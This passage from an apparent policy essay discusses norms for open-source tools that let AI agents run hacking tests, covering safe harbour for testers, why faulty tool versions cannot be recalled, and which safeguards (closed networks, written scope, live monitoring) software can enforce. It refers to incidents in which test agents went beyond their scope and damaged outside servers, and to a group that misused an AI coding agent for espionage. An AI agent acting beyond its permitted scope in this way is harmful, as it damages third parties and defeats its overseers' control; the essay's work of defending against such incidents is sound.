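The protection would have limits. The US Justice Department's definition of good-faith research, which the paper adopts and broadens, covers only work carried out in a way designed to avoid harm. A tester who verified the sandbox but still caused damage might qualify, whereas one who ignored a warning about the network probably would not. A model provider can promise not to enforce its own rights, but it can't give up those of a shop whose server the agent damaged. Attackers would also want the protection, and the espionage group that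 misused Claude Code in 2025 said it was testing defences. This is a good reason to have a university vouch for people beforehand instead of taking their word.

### Why a maintainer can't recall a faulty version

The maintainer of a free tool has no list of who uses it, so can't write to them about a fault the way a car maker can write to owners about faulty brakes. The maintainer also can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

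Suppose 1,000 operators have version 1.4 of a tool when its maintainer discovers that it leaves the network open. The maintainer fixes the fault in version 1.5, posts a warning and withdraws 1.4 from PyPI. Of the operators, 400 install the newest version before each project, so they get the fix automatically. Another 350 have locked their set-up to version 1.4. They will still get 1.4 when they install the tool, because PyPI's usual form of withdrawal lets people install a release if they request that exact version. The remaining 250 use copies that someone pasted into another project, perhaps under a different name, and may not know they have the tool.

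Evaluators lock versions so that they and others can repeat their results, and the 350 are not careless for doing so. Locking makes tests more reliable, but it also keeps faulty versions in use.

Model providers have the same difficulty with open models. The Partnership on AI notes that once a company has released a model's weights, it effectively can't shut down the systems that others build with them.

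A tool could download a short list of faulty versions each time it starts and refuse to run if its own version is on the list. This could reach more people than a notice on a web page. Most evaluation frameworks already need an internet connection to reach the model, and fetching the list reveals little more than the operator's IP address. The check wouldn't work for tests on isolated hardware, for modified copies or for versions released before the maintainer added it.

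The model provider may be in the best position to warn a safety tool's users, because everyone who tests a model through its API has an account and a contact address. If the tool's requests include its name, the provider could forward a maintainer's warning to the customers who use the tool without telling the maintainer who they are. No provider appears to offer this.

### Which norms software can enforce

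| Norm | Proposed or adopted by | Whom it binds | Could a public tool include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Partnership on AI, for models | Nobody | No, the publisher has to decide |
| Network closed unless switched on | Anthropic | Anthropic and evaluators that commit | Yes, with a check at the start |
| Written scope | Anthropic | Anthropic and evaluators that commit | Partly, the operator fills it in |
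| Confirmed solution | Anthropic, AISI | Themselves and evaluators that commit to Anthropic's rules | Partly, the benchmark's author confirms it |
| Target names rechecked | Irregular | Irregular | Yes |
| Live monitoring | Anthropic, AISI | Themselves and evaluators that commit to Anthropic's rules | Yes, at some cost per run |
| Permitted addresses only | AISI | AISI | Yes |
| No live internet in any internal test | Anthropic | Anthropic | Only as a default |
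| Joint review | OpenAI, Irregular | Themselves and their partners | No, a summary screen at most |
| Notifying victims | NIST, NSA and CISA | Nobody, as it is voluntary | No |
| Outside investigation | AISI, Anthropic | Themselves, case by case | No, but the tool can keep the logs |

Software can enforce most of the norms that apply while a test is starting or running. It can do very little to enforce the norms that help a victim afterwards, because they depend on a person admitting a mistake. A maintainer who adopted every norm marked "yes" in the table would address the causes of the Irregular incidents fairly well, but an outsider whose server was damaged would be no better informed.

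### Objections and replies

Volunteers can reasonably complain that nobody pays them to answer security reports, watch for new domain names or write advisories, and some will stop publishing if the norms become too demanding. The norms should therefore require less where the danger is small. A quiz such as SimpleQA gives the model no tools and needs hardly any of these measures. For a tool that gives an agent a command line, a closed network is the most useful measure and should come first, even if the volunteer does nothing else. If nobody has time to maintain a tool, the volunteer can add a label saying so in a minute.

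Hosting services could take over some of the work. The Partnership on AI suggests that model hosts might check the documentation before accepting an upload, and GitHub could in principle do the same for tools that run agents. But the Partnership on AI expects such checks to work poorly for frequently updated projects, and thinks they might make a neutral host more like a publisher. Companies that build free tools into their products could help more simply, by lending maintainers an engineer for a few days.

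A more serious worry is that safety rules will reduce outside scrutiny of AI companies. At the 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence criticised a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues observed that companies' access programmes tend to favour researchers with connections. The response to the 2026 incidents also reduced outside scrutiny. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models but paused its internal ones only briefly. AISI suspended its highest-risk tests for about two months, during which the public had less independent information about what new models could do.

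The main concern is with norms about who may have a tool, because vetted access would exclude researchers without connections as well as criminals. A closed network, a written scope and a monitor come with the tool for anyone who downloads it, so they exclude nobody. It makes sense to rely on these safeguards first and reserve vetting for the few tools that can carry out most of an attack, preferably with a safe harbour for outsiders who report what they find.

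Irregular's concern about realism also matters for safety, because a test without the internet may underestimate what a model could do in an attacker's hands, and a company might then release something more dangerous than it realised. Saved web pages and simulated services can replace some of what is missing, but only what the test's designer thought of. AISI hopes that finer network controls will preserve most of the realism. For tests that need live access, Anthropic decides with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This is a sensible criterion, but few people outside specialist organisations could meet it. Most of them don't need to. A student comparing two models on an old hacking challenge, for example, loses little by running it offline.

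Finally, anyone can delete a safeguard from open code. The Partnership on AI describes the same weakness in open models, which users can retrain to remove restrictions, and calls for research into safeguards that resist retraining. Ordinary software leaves little room for similar research, because a programmer who can read a start-up check can quickly remove it.

The Partnership on AI separates reckless use, which comes from ignorance or poor judgement, from deliberate misuse, and argues that the two need different policies. A default that blocks network access can help prevent accidents even though users can delete it, because an operator who never thought about the network has no reason to do so. Criminals can simply delete it, so the publisher's only real opportunity to stop them is before release, when it can still withhold the tool or leave something out.
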